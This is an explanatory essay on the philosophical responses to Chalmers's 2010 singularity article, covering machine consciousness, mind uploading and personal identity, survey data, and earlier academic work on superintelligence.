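Philosophers still dispute the fading qualia argument. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) considers it the strongest argument that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of, but tries to raise doubts about it. A blog post, *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), describes it as enticing but unsuccessful.

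The case against fading seems the easiest place to attack. In the thought experiment, the person is bound to go on saying that nothing has changed, because the chips send the same signals to the mouth, so what they say is no evidence that the experience is still there. Chalmers relies instead on the idea that a person could not sincerely believe something so false about their own mind. A biological theorist can reply that chips might not support beliefs either, in which case the person has gradually lost the ability to believe anything, true or false. Real people are also sometimes badly wrong about their experience. Some patients who have gone blind through brain damage insist that they can see. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the damage has also disrupted their thinking, while in Chalmers's case all the processing is intact.

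The argument makes functionalism more plausible but does not prove it. It also applies only to systems that closely copy a brain's organization, so it leaves open whether a machine organized quite differently would be conscious.

Chalmers also predicted that once people had friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behaved normally, few would seriously doubt that these friends and relatives were conscious. He is probably right about what people would believe, but they would be just as convinced if consciousness did fade in such brains.

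### Dennett, Kurzweil and Brown on consciousness

Three of the commentators wrote mainly about consciousness. In *The Mystery of David Chalmers*, Dennett (2012) treated the article as a mystery story. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Chalmers’ Singularity* (2012), he praised it as "a cunningly devised intellectual trap" whose solution comes only at the very end. Chalmers understood him to mean that the hidden subject was Chalmers's own theory of consciousness. He called this a misreading and said that his views on consciousness played only a marginal role. That is true of his dualism, but his functionalism matters more, because without it he would have no reason to want to upload.

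Dennett liked the replacement argument but thought it should have changed Chalmers's mind about whether there is a gap between the physical facts and consciousness. Dennett denies that there is one. In his view, someone who understood everything a brain does would have nothing left to explain. He wondered why Chalmers still believes in a gap if nobody can take fading qualia seriously.

Chalmers answered that fading qualia are strange but logically possible, which is enough for an epistemic gap. His more important answer was that the argument only compares two systems, and its conclusion is that if a brain is conscious, so is its silicon copy. He summarized this as "epistemic gap in, epistemic gap out", meaning that people should see the same gap between chips and experience as they see between neurons and experience, if they see one at all.

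This answers the charge of inconsistency, but Dennett could raise a related objection. Chalmers rejects fading because he thinks a person's experience cannot differ much from their judgements about it. If experience consists of what the brain does, that close connection is easy to explain. A dualist needs a further law of nature to explain it. This makes Dennett's view simpler on this point, though it doesn't show that there is no gap.

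Dennett also offered seven psychological reasons why Chalmers might hold his view, including faith and fame. Chalmers replied that far too many people share it for such explanations to work. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem of consciousness, and 30% took the opposite view. Chalmers also apologized for not citing Dennett's 1978 story "Where Am I?", which had influenced his discussion of uploading.

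Kurzweil agreed with Chalmers on most of this. Chalmers reports that Kurzweil accepted that there is a hard problem, thought that believing in anyone else's consciousness takes a "leap of faith", and thought that machines that appear to be conscious will almost certainly be conscious. Chalmers welcomed the agreement because it suggested that his combination of views was not just a personal oddity. However, the replacement argument does not support Kurzweil's last claim, because it concerns systems that share a brain's internal organization. A machine could appear conscious without sharing that organization, as Block's machine with its stored replies would.

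The philosopher Richard Brown used simulated worlds to argue that a materialist, someone who holds that everything is physical, could accept zombies. A zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a conscious being but has no consciousness. Chalmers has long argued that zombies are logically possible and that materialism is therefore false. Brown's argument was that if only biological brains are conscious, a perfect simulation of a person, inside a perfect simulation of our physics, would not be conscious. He counted the simulation as a physical duplicate of the person, so it would be a zombie even if materialism were true.

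Chalmers replied that a simulation of a brain is not a physical duplicate of one, because the brain is made of neurons and the simulation of silicon. It would look like a brain to other inhabitants of the simulated world, but a liquid that looks like water need not be water. Brown has described a *functional* duplicate without consciousness, which people who hold biological theories of consciousness already accept is possible. The reply works. It also shows how much the replacement argument has to establish, because an upload is a functional duplicate, not a physical one.

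### BioDave and DigiDave

Even if an upload is conscious, it may be somebody else. A twin who matched you molecule for molecule would have the same organization and the same kinds of experience, but you would still die if someone killed you and spared the twin. So the replacement argument cannot show whether you would survive. Chalmers gave one argument that you would not survive and another that you would. Both draw heavily on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who discussed similar cases of teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter.

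The pessimistic argument starts with nondestructive uploading. Technicians scan Dave yesterday and leave his brain unharmed. Today there are two conscious beings, BioDave with the old brain and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and his friends, while DigiDave is a copy. The argument then runs:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
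2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The reason for the middle step is that destroying the brain does nothing to improve the copy. Someone can resist the step by holding that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them. On that view, Dave continues as BioDave if BioDave exists, and as DigiDave if he doesn't. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to a brain in another room, although nothing about DigiDave himself is different.

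An optimist could instead insist that DigiDave is Dave in both cases. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so he must be Dave too. The two would then be the same person, which is hard to believe once they are having different experiences.

Chalmers thought the optimist's best reply was to treat the case as fission. If surgeons separated the two halves of your brain and put them into different bodies, and both went on thinking much as you do, neither would be identical to you, for the reason just given. But Parfit argued that your relation to each of them would be as good as survival. In the same way, Dave might survive as both BioDave and DigiDave. This is a good reply, but if DigiDave is an equally good continuation of Dave, it isn't obvious why only BioDave should keep Dave's house.

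### A hundred monthly replacements

The optimistic argument starts with gradual uploading. Each month, engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that works in the same way, until after 100 months nothing biological is left. Call the person after *n* months Daveₙ. The argument is:

1. For every *n* below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
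3. Therefore, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

If Dave survives each month's operation, he survives the whole process, by the logical rule that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. A critic therefore has to say that one of the monthly operations kills him. If engineers instead replaced one neuron at a time, the critic would have to say that losing a single neuron can kill a person and, since neurons die in all of us, that we might be dying without noticing.

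The argument has the same form as a well-known puzzle about heaps of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap. Perhaps survival also comes in degrees. If it matched the share of the original brain that remained, Dave would survive 99% as Dave₁, half as Dave₅₀, and not at all as Dave₁₀₀. Chalmers saw no reason to think that Dave was dying slowly rather than living on. He noted that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, so the same reasoning might imply that we all die gradually in the course of ordinary life.

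Chalmers also gave a more direct reason for optimism. If Dave stays awake while the engineers replace his neurons one at a time, no single replacement interrupts his consciousness. The result is one continuous stream of consciousness, which Chalmers thought an extremely strong basis for saying that the same person exists throughout.

Chalmers then imagined speeding the process up. If Dave survives when it takes years, it is hard to see why he should die when it takes hours, minutes or seconds. The limit is to replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading. So the optimistic argument seems to contradict the argument about BioDave, and at least one of them must be wrong.

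This last stretch is weaker than the rest, because it depends on another series of small changes. A pessimist can say that survival depends on the intermediate stages. Most people would say that a ship is still the same ship if shipwrights replace its planks over several years, whereas an exact duplicate built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers considered this the pessimist's best reply. But he worried that the question about the ship might only be about how we use words, while the question of whether we survive seems to be about something deeper.

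### What kind of fact is survival?

That worry leads to a disagreement about what we are asking. Suppose you know every physical fact about Dave's upload, and everything that Dave and DigiDave think and feel at each moment. On the **further-fact view**, you may still not know whether Dave survived, even though the question has a true answer. On the **deflationary view**, there is nothing more to find out. DigiDave has Dave's memories and personality but not his brain, and no deeper fact settles whether he is Dave. We may have imagined such a fact, but on this view there is none even when we wake up after an ordinary night's sleep.

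Chalmers did not know which view was right, so he worked out what each would mean for someone considering an upload:

| | Gradual uploading | Destructive uploading |
|---|---|---|
| **Further-fact view** | Very probably survival | Unclear |
| **Deflationary view** | Close to as good as ordinary survival | Reasonably close to as good |

Gradual uploading is the better option on both views, and Chalmers was certain that it is the safest method. He said he would be happy to undergo it if the alternative were living on in an increasingly slow biological body, but would hesitate before destructive uploading. However, gradual uploading is safest only in comparison with other methods of uploading, and if biological theories of consciousness are right, it also produces a machine that feels nothing. It is also unlikely to come first, since many people expect destructive uploading to arrive earlier.

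People who die before any method is ready might have their brains frozen. Nobody knew whether freezing preserved enough information, but if it did, Chalmers thought that reviving a frozen brain would be like waking someone from a long coma. As a last resort, a superintelligence might rebuild a person from brain scans, videos, writings and other people's memories. He asked whether a rebuilt Einstein would be Einstein. One difficulty is that if you had an identical twin, a reconstruction of you would also be a reconstruction of your twin, and it can't be both of you. He joked that he was writing about the subject partly in the hope that our successors would reconstruct him.

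### Corabi and Schneider on jumping between places

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubted that anyone could survive uploading. As Chalmers reports their argument, a person who underwent destructive uploading might be in Australia at one moment and in a computer in the United States the next, without passing through the places in between, and objects do not move like that.

Chalmers answered with the example of Yale University, which moved to New Haven in the early eighteenth century. A decree could have moved it instantly, without the university crossing the land between. Databases can move in a similar way. But a university's location depends partly on people's agreement, and most of us do not think a decree could settle whether we are alive. Chalmers had warned against drawing conclusions about persons from ships for this kind of reason. The database is a better example,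 though anyone who thinks a person is an animal will deny that we are much like databases.

Corabi and Schneider also thought that gradual uploading involves a jump, at the moment when the computer assembles the data and the copy comes to life. Chalmers replied that gradual uploading, as he understands it, has no such moment. The brain goes from fully biological to 99% biological, then 98%, and each new part is connected to the rest as soon as it starts working, so any change in the person's location happens one neuron at a time.

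They also argued that a person might be uploaded gradually to two places at once, so that one stream of consciousness continued in both. Chalmers doubted that this was easy to arrange. A spare set of chips that did not affect the brain would be only a backup. If both sets affected the brain, they would more naturally count as parts of a single system. If the two eventually separated, it would be another case of fission, no more puzzling than dividing a brain.

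### Dainton and Blackmore on what continues

The philosopher Barry Dainton agreed that continuity of consciousness is what matters, but saw a tension in Chalmers's position. If a continuous stream of consciousness guarantees survival, no further fact is missing, and a deflationist has nothing to deny. Chalmers replied that continuity might be the best guide to survival without being a perfect one. It is at least conceivable that one self could replace another in the middle of a stream without anyone noticing.

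Dreamless sleep is a problem for any such theory, because it interrupts the stream every night. Dainton's solution, roughly, is that you are the person who fell asleep if the experiences before and after would have formed a single stream had you stayed conscious. On his view, a person survives gradual uploading but not destructive uploading, because nothing could have carried the stream across. Chalmers wasn't sure that this solved the problem, because the experiences before and after an interruption might belong to two people even if they would have belonged to one without it. Still, he agreed with Dainton about gradual uploading. They differed mainly because Chalmers left open whether a person might also survive destructive uploading.

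Dainton also questioned what kind of world an upload would live in. Chalmers had argued elsewhere that tables and chairs in a simulated universe would be real objects made of computation. Dainton objected that they would not be in a real *space*, because the processes inside the computer do not have the right spatial arrangement. Chalmers considered this the best way to resist his argument. He answered that modern physics has already replaced space as we naturally imagine it, yet we still say that things are in space because something else plays its role. He argued that something in a simulation could play that role too.

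The psychologist Susan Blackmore denied that there is any lasting self, and Chalmers thought she put the position well. On this view, we have no special reason to care about our own future selves the way we usually do. We might still care about finishing our projects, and a society in which people look after their future selves may be better for everyone.

His reply suggests that he had moved towards Blackmore. In 2010 he was undecided between the further-fact and deflationary views. In 2012 he was somewhat more sympathetic to the deflationary view and inclined towards its extreme form, on which special concern for one's own future is irrational or at least has no rational basis. He admitted that he could not abandon this concern, whether or not there were reasons for it. He concluded that if we came to care about our uploaded selves as we now care about our biological ones, uploading would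 be on a par with ordinary survival. On this view, the decision to upload depends on what a person cares about, and someone who cares only about their biological future would have no reason to upload and would not be making a mistake.

### What other philosophers think

Chalmers cited the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which 931 professional philosophers gave their views on thirty questions. None of the questions was about uploading, but one asked about teletransportation. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% towards the view that the traveller dies. As Chalmers reports, their answers varied a great deal with what they thought personal identity consists in:

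| What a person's survival depends on | Share of philosophers | Of these, said teletransportation is survival | Of these, said it is death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological continuity | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| A further fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

The organizers repeated the survey in 2020 with a wider group and added a question about uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain. Of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered, 27% accepted or leaned towards survival and 54% towards death. They were more pessimistic about uploading than about teletransportation, which 35% now called survival and 40% death. This makes sense, because the teletransporter at least produces another living brain.

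Doubts about machine consciousness probably explain only part of this pessimism. In the same survey, 39% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 27% rejected the idea. So many of those who answered "death" apparently accepted that an upload might be conscious but did not think it would be the original person.

The result counts against Chalmers's tentative optimism about destructive uploading, as far as a vote can. It bears less on his more confident claim about gradual uploading, because the question did not specify how quickly the emulation would replace the brain, and some who answered "death" may have been thinking of a sudden replacement.

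## Was this academic philosophy's first serious engagement with the idea?

Philosophers had argued about personal survival and machine consciousness for decades before 2010, but few had asked whether machines might design ever more intelligent machines. Several people involved in the symposium thought Chalmers was the first to examine this question properly.

### The claims

Awret wrote that Chalmers was the first to give a "detailed comprehensive philosophical analysis" of the singularity, meaning one that covers the prospects for an intelligence explosion together with consciousness, identity and the relationship between facts and values. In *Can intelligence explode?*, Hutter (2012) made almost the same claim, but limited it to analyses in respected philosophy journals. Some enthusiasts online left out "comprehensive" and called Chalmers the first to publish a major philosophy journal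 article on the subject.

None of these people was a neutral judge. Awret was introducing two issues built around the article, Hutter had written for one of them, and the enthusiasts were pleased to be able to cite a leading philosopher of mind.

Chalmers did not claim that his article was academic philosophy's first serious engagement with the idea. In the 2010 article, he wrote that people had mostly discussed it on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. He suggested that academics had resisted it because it was so speculative. Two years later, he said that one of his aims had been to give the discussion "a somewhat clearer and more rigorous analytic footing". He also listed Bostrom, Hanson, Hofstadter and Moravec among the academics who had already written about the subject, though only Bostrom was primarily a philosopher.

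Goertzel (2015) agreed with this modest account in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name. Readers who knew the work of Vinge and Kurzweil had met Chalmers's main arguments before, in a looser form. Goertzel thought Chalmers's contribution was a "full-on analytic-philosophy treatment", which had some value. For example, it made clear that the vagueness of the word "intelligence" is no objection to the argument.

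### Bostrom's earlier articles

Bostrom has the strongest competing claim to priority. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he made a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033. He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with trends in computer hardware, and considered how people might create the software. The article first appeared in a futures studies journal, but a philosophy journal, *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations*, reprinted its twenty pages in 2006, four years before Chalmers's article.

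Bostrom also debated the subject with critics in print. The journal *Futures* published his article "When Machines Outsmart Humans" in 2003, and five people commented on it. He replied in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, where he restated his three claims: that there was a substantial probability that machines would outsmart humans within fifty years, that the consequences would be immense, and that people should therefore pay serious attention to the possibility.

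Several objections in this exchange resemble ones that Chalmers later faced:

- **Senses and culture.** Ellen Jenkins thought Bostrom had treated a machine's contact with the world as a trivial problem, and had left out emotion and culture. Bostrom pointed out that people with severe sensory or motor disabilities can develop normal mental abilities, although they take in less information than cameras and microphones could give a computer.
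- **Who benefits.** Steve Fuller objected that inventions change history only when many ordinary people can use them. Bostrom replied that programs are cheap to copy, and that even a few intelligent machines could invent things that affect everyone.
- **Complexity.** Jerry Ravetz argued that larger programs have more faults, which cancel out the gains from faster computers. Bostrom thought this applied mainly to traditional programming. Brains work reliably although they consist of unreliable parts, so a machine modelled on them might tolerate faults too.
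- **Whether to build it.** Rakesh Kapoor thought intelligent machines were undesirable and asked whether they would help to end poverty, war and climate change. Bostrom answered that a technology could be very valuable if it helped even slightly with one of these problems.

The fifth commentator, Graham Molitor, seemed to accept Bostrom's main claims. Fuller and Ravetz were both known for work on the philosophy and social study of science, so the exchange was at least partly within academic philosophy.

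The *Futures* exchange was much narrower than the later symposium, however. Bostrom and his critics mostly discussed whether machines would reach the human level, and he assumed in his reply that superhuman machines would follow soon after. Chalmers argued separately for the step beyond the human level and for the further step to superintelligence. The exchange is a precedent for academic debate about superintelligence, but it barely covers Good's idea that each machine could design a better one.

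### Moravec and Hofstadter

Moravec's *Mind Children* is closer to Chalmers's article in scope. It discusses machines that surpass people, the gradual transfer of a mind to a computer, and whether the person would survive the transfer. Harvard University Press, a leading academic publisher, published it in 1988. But Moravec was a roboticist writing for general readers, and he did not set out an argument with premises that a critic could accept or reject one at a time.

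Hofstadter brought the subject into universities more directly. He organized a symposium on the prospect of superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and another at Stanford in April 2000. The Stanford symposium was about whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, a question that alluded to Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. That book and one by Moravec, both recent, had prompted the event. The speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Hofstadter, the astronomer Frank Drake, the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, the software engineer Bill Joy and the technology writer Kevin Kelly.

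Kelly later insisted in *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, on his blog The Technium, that "the question was serious". The Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the event the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. The institute promotes nanotechnology and was an enthusiastic audience, but the speaker list supports its view that this was more than a fringe meeting.

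The debate had an obvious gap as philosophy, since none of the nine speakers was primarily a philosopher and, by one account, Hofstadter invited nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain. Searle, the best-known critic of machine understanding, had published a hostile review of Kurzweil's book a year earlier, and the two had then exchanged replies. Searle argued that faster computers would be no closer to understanding or consciousness, however well they played chess.

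### Philosophers on nearby questions

The dispute between Searle and Kurzweil was serious, but it was about whether machines could have minds. Chalmers's main argument does not depend on the answer, because machines that design better machines would be a concern even if Searle were right.

John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) came closer to the practical question. Leslie, a philosopher, examined how likely humanity is to die out, and included replacement by intelligent machines among many possible dangers. But the book's main philosophical subject is an argument about probability that starts from how early or late each of us was born among all the people who will ever live.

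Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who moved into AI research, wrote about the range of possible minds in 1984. He thought researchers should map the many ways minds can differ and stop looking for a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. Chalmers's argument depends on the structure of this range. Sloman's map could have been a useful starting point, but he was classifying minds and did not ask whether each kind could design a better one.

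The word "singularity" had also appeared in the title of a philosophy article before Chalmers used it. In *The Singularity*, published in the journal *Cosmos and History*, Zimmerman (2008) argued that people who hope for superhuman successors draw, knowingly or not, on the Christian idea that humans can become godlike. He traced this idea from St Paul through Luther and Hegel to Kurzweil. Hegel held that God becomes fully real only as humanity reaches complete self-knowledge, and Kurzweil similarly pictures our artificial descendants spreading intelligence throughout the universe.

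Zimmerman also asked what these enthusiasts meant by "intelligence" and found that they had no common definition, which is one of the problems Chalmers tried to solve. But Zimmerman was mainly interested in where their hopes came from, and religious origins wouldn't make their beliefs false.

### Which "first"?

The answer depends on how one words the claim:

| Chalmers was the first to … | Earlier work | Is it true? |
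|---|---|---|
| take the idea seriously as an academic | Good in 1965, Moravec in 1988 | No |
| take it seriously as a philosopher | Bostrom in 1998 | No |
| publish on the subject in a philosophy journal | Bostrom's reprint in 2006, Zimmerman in 2008 | No |
| debate superintelligence with critics in an academic journal | Bostrom in *Futures* in 2003 | No |
| analyse the argument in detail, together with values, consciousness and survival, as a philosopher | None of the works above | Probably |

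Awret's claim is close to the last of these, and his words "detailed" and "comprehensive" make it defensible. Without them, it would be false.

The claim about a "major philosophy journal article" is harder to judge because "major" could describe the article or the journal. Chalmers's article was certainly major. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* was well known to consciousness researchers, and Chalmers had published there on the hard problem in the 1990s. But it was interdisciplinary, and Awret described its purpose as exploring controversies in science and the humanities.

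Readers disagreed about the journal's standing. In *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, an online discussion from March 2012, one person had looked through back issues and was far from impressed. They had also found a ranking that put the journal above *Noûs* and *Ethics*, two of the most respected philosophy journals, and wondered whether the scale was broken. If the ranking counted citations, it would have favored a journal that scientists also read, so a high place would not show that philosophers thought more of it.

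*The Philosophical Quarterly*, a leading general philosophy journal, had already published Bostrom's argument about living in a simulation in 2003. Philosophers were therefore willing to read about what extremely powerful computers might do, but Bostrom's article did not argue that machines would bring about an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's article went further into the subject, but it appeared in a journal less central to the profession.

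Academic writing on the subject still seemed thin to some people after the symposium. In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Brundage (2015) wrote that discussion of long-term risks from AI had previously been mostly confined to conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books. Risk is only one part of Chalmers's article, but Brundage evidently did not think that two special issues had created an established field.

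### Who took part

The 26 commentaries had 28 authors, because two were co-written. Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. There was one author each from cultural studies, cybernetics, economics, mathematics, neuroscience, physics, psychiatry and psychology. The remaining three were two writers and Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute.

Chalmers also sorted the articles by their attitude to a singularity. He thought about four endorsed it wholeheartedly, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. He did not place Brown's article on zombies in any group. Counting authors instead of articles shows how the professions differed:

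| Authors | Wholeheartedly in favour | Sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Wholly sceptical | Not placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers (9) | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI researchers (8) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Others (11) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The philosophers were mostly sympathetic, but none was wholeheartedly in favour. They were not a representative sample of the profession, because philosophers who thought the subject silly had little reason to write about it.

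The categories are also rough. Chalmers put Hutter among the wholehearted supporters. But Hanson reported in *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Hutter was not sure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to thinking faster. Chalmers does not count speed alone as greater intelligence, so Hutter's support was qualified.

### Did the philosophers engage with the argument?

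Twelve of the 26 articles were mainly about whether there would be a singularity, or human-level AI at all. Philosophers wrote or co-wrote only three of the twelve: Bringsjord's, Prinz's, and the one by Shulman and Bostrom. Five of the other six philosophers wrote about consciousness or personal identity, and the sixth, Eric Steinhart, wrote about religion and metaphysics.

Most of the philosophers chose the parts of Chalmers's article closest to existing philosophical debates. This was a reasonable use of their expertise and produced some of the best discussion in the symposium, especially on whether a person could survive gradual uploading. But it left few people to examine the new part of the article, and nobody focused on the proportionality thesis, on which the intelligence explosion depends.

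The sceptics did not make up for this. Of the seven who wholly rejected a singularity, only Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky examined the arguments in detail, and only Bringsjord was a professional philosopher. The three mild sceptics engaged with the arguments at least a little. Detailed sceptical examination took up little of the first issue, whose thirteen commentaries fill 199 pages, according to Imprint Academic's contents list. The three contributors to that issue who wholly rejected a singularity have 30 of those pages. McDermott, the only one of them to examine the argument closely, has six pages, while Dainton's article on simulations and survival has 44.

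The line-up could have been stronger. An early announcement listed Ned Block and Paul Churchland among the philosophers who had agreed to contribute, but neither appears in the published issues. Chalmers used a behavioural definition to set Block's objection aside, and it would have been useful to know whether Block accepted it. Churchland had long argued that people should understand the mind through neural networks, the technology that later produced the most capable AI. Kelly and the science-fiction writer Robert Sawyer were also listed but did not appear.

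Two contributors thought the subject deserved less attention. McDermott considered environmental catastrophe more important, followed by nuclear war, and Dennett was more concerned about people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a subject can be worth discussing even if others matter more. He wanted a hundred people to work on a singularity, which would still leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment. His reply answers the claim that nobody should work on the subject, but McDermott and Dennett could still fairly say that their own time was better spent on other things.

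Hanson was unimpressed by the first issue for a different reason. He wrote that he had not learned much new from it, and judged Hutter's commentary the best apart from his own. Hanson had been debating these questions since the 1990s, so the symposium was less useful to him than to philosophers who had never considered them.

### Schmidhuber's complaint

In *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012), Schmidhuber argued that progress towards self-improving AI was already well beyond what many of the philosophers knew about. He wanted them to stop "rehashing well-trodden topics of the previous millennium" and look at recent results.

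Schmidhuber was partly right. Chalmers had said little about machine learning, and Schmidhuber's own laboratory was already winning image recognition contests with neural networks. A philosopher who had followed that research closely in 2012 would have been better prepared for the next decade. But Schmidhuber recommended that Chalmers look at his work on Gödel machines, which takes a different approach from neural networks.

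Knowing more about AI would not have settled the main dispute either, because the AI researchers in the symposium knew the field well and still disagreed. Schmidhuber and Hutter expected a singularity, while McDermott and Aleksander rejected the idea. Many of Chalmers's questions also do not depend on the latest results. A report that one program can improve itself does not show whether each improvement will be smaller than the last, or whether a person survives being uploaded.

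### Tipler's argument from physics

Frank Tipler offered a proof that a singularity must happen. Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, claimed to derive it from the known laws of physics. As Chalmers summarizes the argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If the universe expanded forever, its black holes would evaporate. This would violate unitarity, the principle of quantum mechanics that information is never lost. So the universe must eventually collapse.
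2. A collapse would violate the second law of thermodynamics, which says that disorder never decreases overall, unless the universe has no event horizons (boundaries that signals cannot cross).
3. To avoid event horizons, the universe must be closed and must go through an infinite series of compressions, which no unintelligent process could bring about.
4. Carbon-based life could not survive so close to the final collapse. So there must be artificial intelligence.

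Tipler added that a singularity would be good, because without one all life would eventually end. He also thought that science and rationality contain an ethical system that would stop AI from destroying humanity.

Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to assess the physics in Tipler's argument, but he expected most physicists to question several steps, including the claims that evaporating black holes violate unitarity and that the universe must collapse. He also found two gaps that don't depend on the physics. Some natural form of intelligence that is not based on carbon might fill the role Tipler gave to AI equally well. Tipler also had not shown that this role requires more than human-level intelligence, so his argument would not establish a singularity even if the rest were correct.

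Tipler's argument also has little to do with Chalmers's timetable of centuries. Any collapse of the universe is billions of years away, so the argument could be right even if nobody built AI for the next million years.

Tipler's article damaged the symposium's reputation with some readers. In the online discussion of March 2012, one of them objected that most cosmologists reject a closed universe, called the paper terrible and asked whether the journal was peer-reviewed. Another reader replied that special issues often receive only light review, but did not know whether that had happened here. Because the journal printed such different views, Chalmers got a wide range of critics, but publication in the symposium is weak evidence that an argument is sound.

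### Science fiction and a series of gods

Two commentators wrote about where the idea of a singularity came from and what it resembles. The writer Damien Broderick surveyed science fiction. He described technological change as a series of S-shaped curves, in which each new technology takes over as the previous one levels off, until nobody can predict what comes next. He also recalled that the writer G. Harry Stine had complained in 1961 that science fiction was too conservative, and had said the same in 1985 and again in 1996, when Broderick asked him about it.

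Chalmers found these connections fascinating but noticed that few of the stories contain an intelligence explosion; most just have beings more intelligent than humans. Even Vinge wrote less than one might expect about machines that design better machines. The closest example Chalmers knew was John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution", in which humans under attack by aliens build machines that design ever more intelligent machines, which finally win the war. Campbell's story described the basic mechanism in 1932, more than thirty years before Good's article.

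Steinhart (2012), in *The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind*, looked for connections with theology and metaphysics. He agreed with Chalmers that philosophers had neglected the subject, and said he would be provocative to interest more of them. He pointed out that many thinkers, including Hegel, the American philosopher Charles Peirce and the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, had portrayed the universe as a process in which intelligence keeps rising. He also compared uploading with the resurrection of the body. He argued that if a computer could recreate a person, people could at least understand how bodily life after death might work without appealing to a religious mystery.

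Steinhart's most original suggestion applies Good's mechanism to gods. A familiar objection to the argument that a god designed the universe is that the god would then need a designer too. Steinhart accepts this and asks what the series of designers would look like. He thinks the only option without an obvious fatal flaw is that each god is less perfect than the one it designs. The series starts with a very limited god and improves with each generation, like Chalmers's series of machines. Each god also creates a better universe than its predecessor did.

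Steinhart calls this theory atheistic because the series contains no perfect being. He also thinks it makes the singularity much harder to refute, because if no singularity happens here, our universe may just be too primitive, and the singularity will happen in one of its descendants. But the theory then no longer predicts a singularity in our universe, and that prediction is what made the idea important to us. Chalmers's claim about the coming centuries is more useful because it could turn out to be false.

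Steinhart compares the series of gods to the whole numbers, which have no largest member. But as with the series of machines, the improvements could shrink so that no god would be much better than the first few.

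## What did later writers keep from Chalmers's version?

Writers on superintelligence after 2012 often cited Chalmers, but most used only parts of his argument, such as the three levels of AI, the idea of an extendible method and the proportionality thesis. They used his defeaters less, and rarely used the version of his argument that avoids a general measure of intelligence.

### The volume of 2012

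*Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, collected essays for and against a singularity from scientists, philosophers and futurists. Eight of the symposium's authors took part, including Steinhart, one of the editors. The introduction calls Chalmers's article and the discussion it inspired "notable", but argues differently that technological progress has long been accelerating, that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several more decades, and that progress will then transform our bodies, minds and societies. This argument would fail if technological progress in general slowed down, but Chalmers's could still hold because it requires only machines that can design better machines.

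The chapter closest to Chalmers's argument is "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute. They argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI would follow through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value. They merged Chalmers's extension and amplification premises into one step and replaced his "within centuries" with a date. They supported that step less with an induction than with the practical advantages of software, which people can copy, speed up and edit.

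Muehlhauser and Salamon kept some of Chalmers's defeaters, renamed them "speed bumps", and cited him for the view that disinclination is the most likely one. Chalmers's conclusion applies only if there are no defeaters, so it would still be true if a war prevented AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon were estimating what will actually happen, so the possibility of such a war makes their prediction less likely to come true. They also defended extendible methods against McDermott's theorem, using the rebuttal that McDermott accepted.

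In the same volume, Muehlhauser and Helm list Chalmers's article among nine works that warn of disaster if a very powerful AI has goals different from ours. Citing the article this way relies on Chalmers's authority without using his argument.

Sceptics kept more of the structure. In a chapter, Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors credited Good with the argument and Chalmers with having "polished" it. They restated it as three premises leading from AI to AI+ to AI++, but dropped the time limits and the words "absent defeaters". Without these qualifications, the conclusion is that superintelligence will come whatever happens, which is much easier to attack.

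They called belief in the conclusion "fideistic", meaning based on faith without enough evidence, because they thought the premises were not even probable. Part of their evidence was that a toddler was far better at language than any machine, and that no machine could write a program to compute an arbitrary function from its mathematical description, even for functions simple enough for an introductory programming class. Today's language models do such exercises easily, so this evidence no longer supports their view.

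They also objected that nobody had explained what the difference in intelligence between humans and AI+ would be. Chalmers's version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence answers this well, because a defender can instead name a particular capacity, such as programming.

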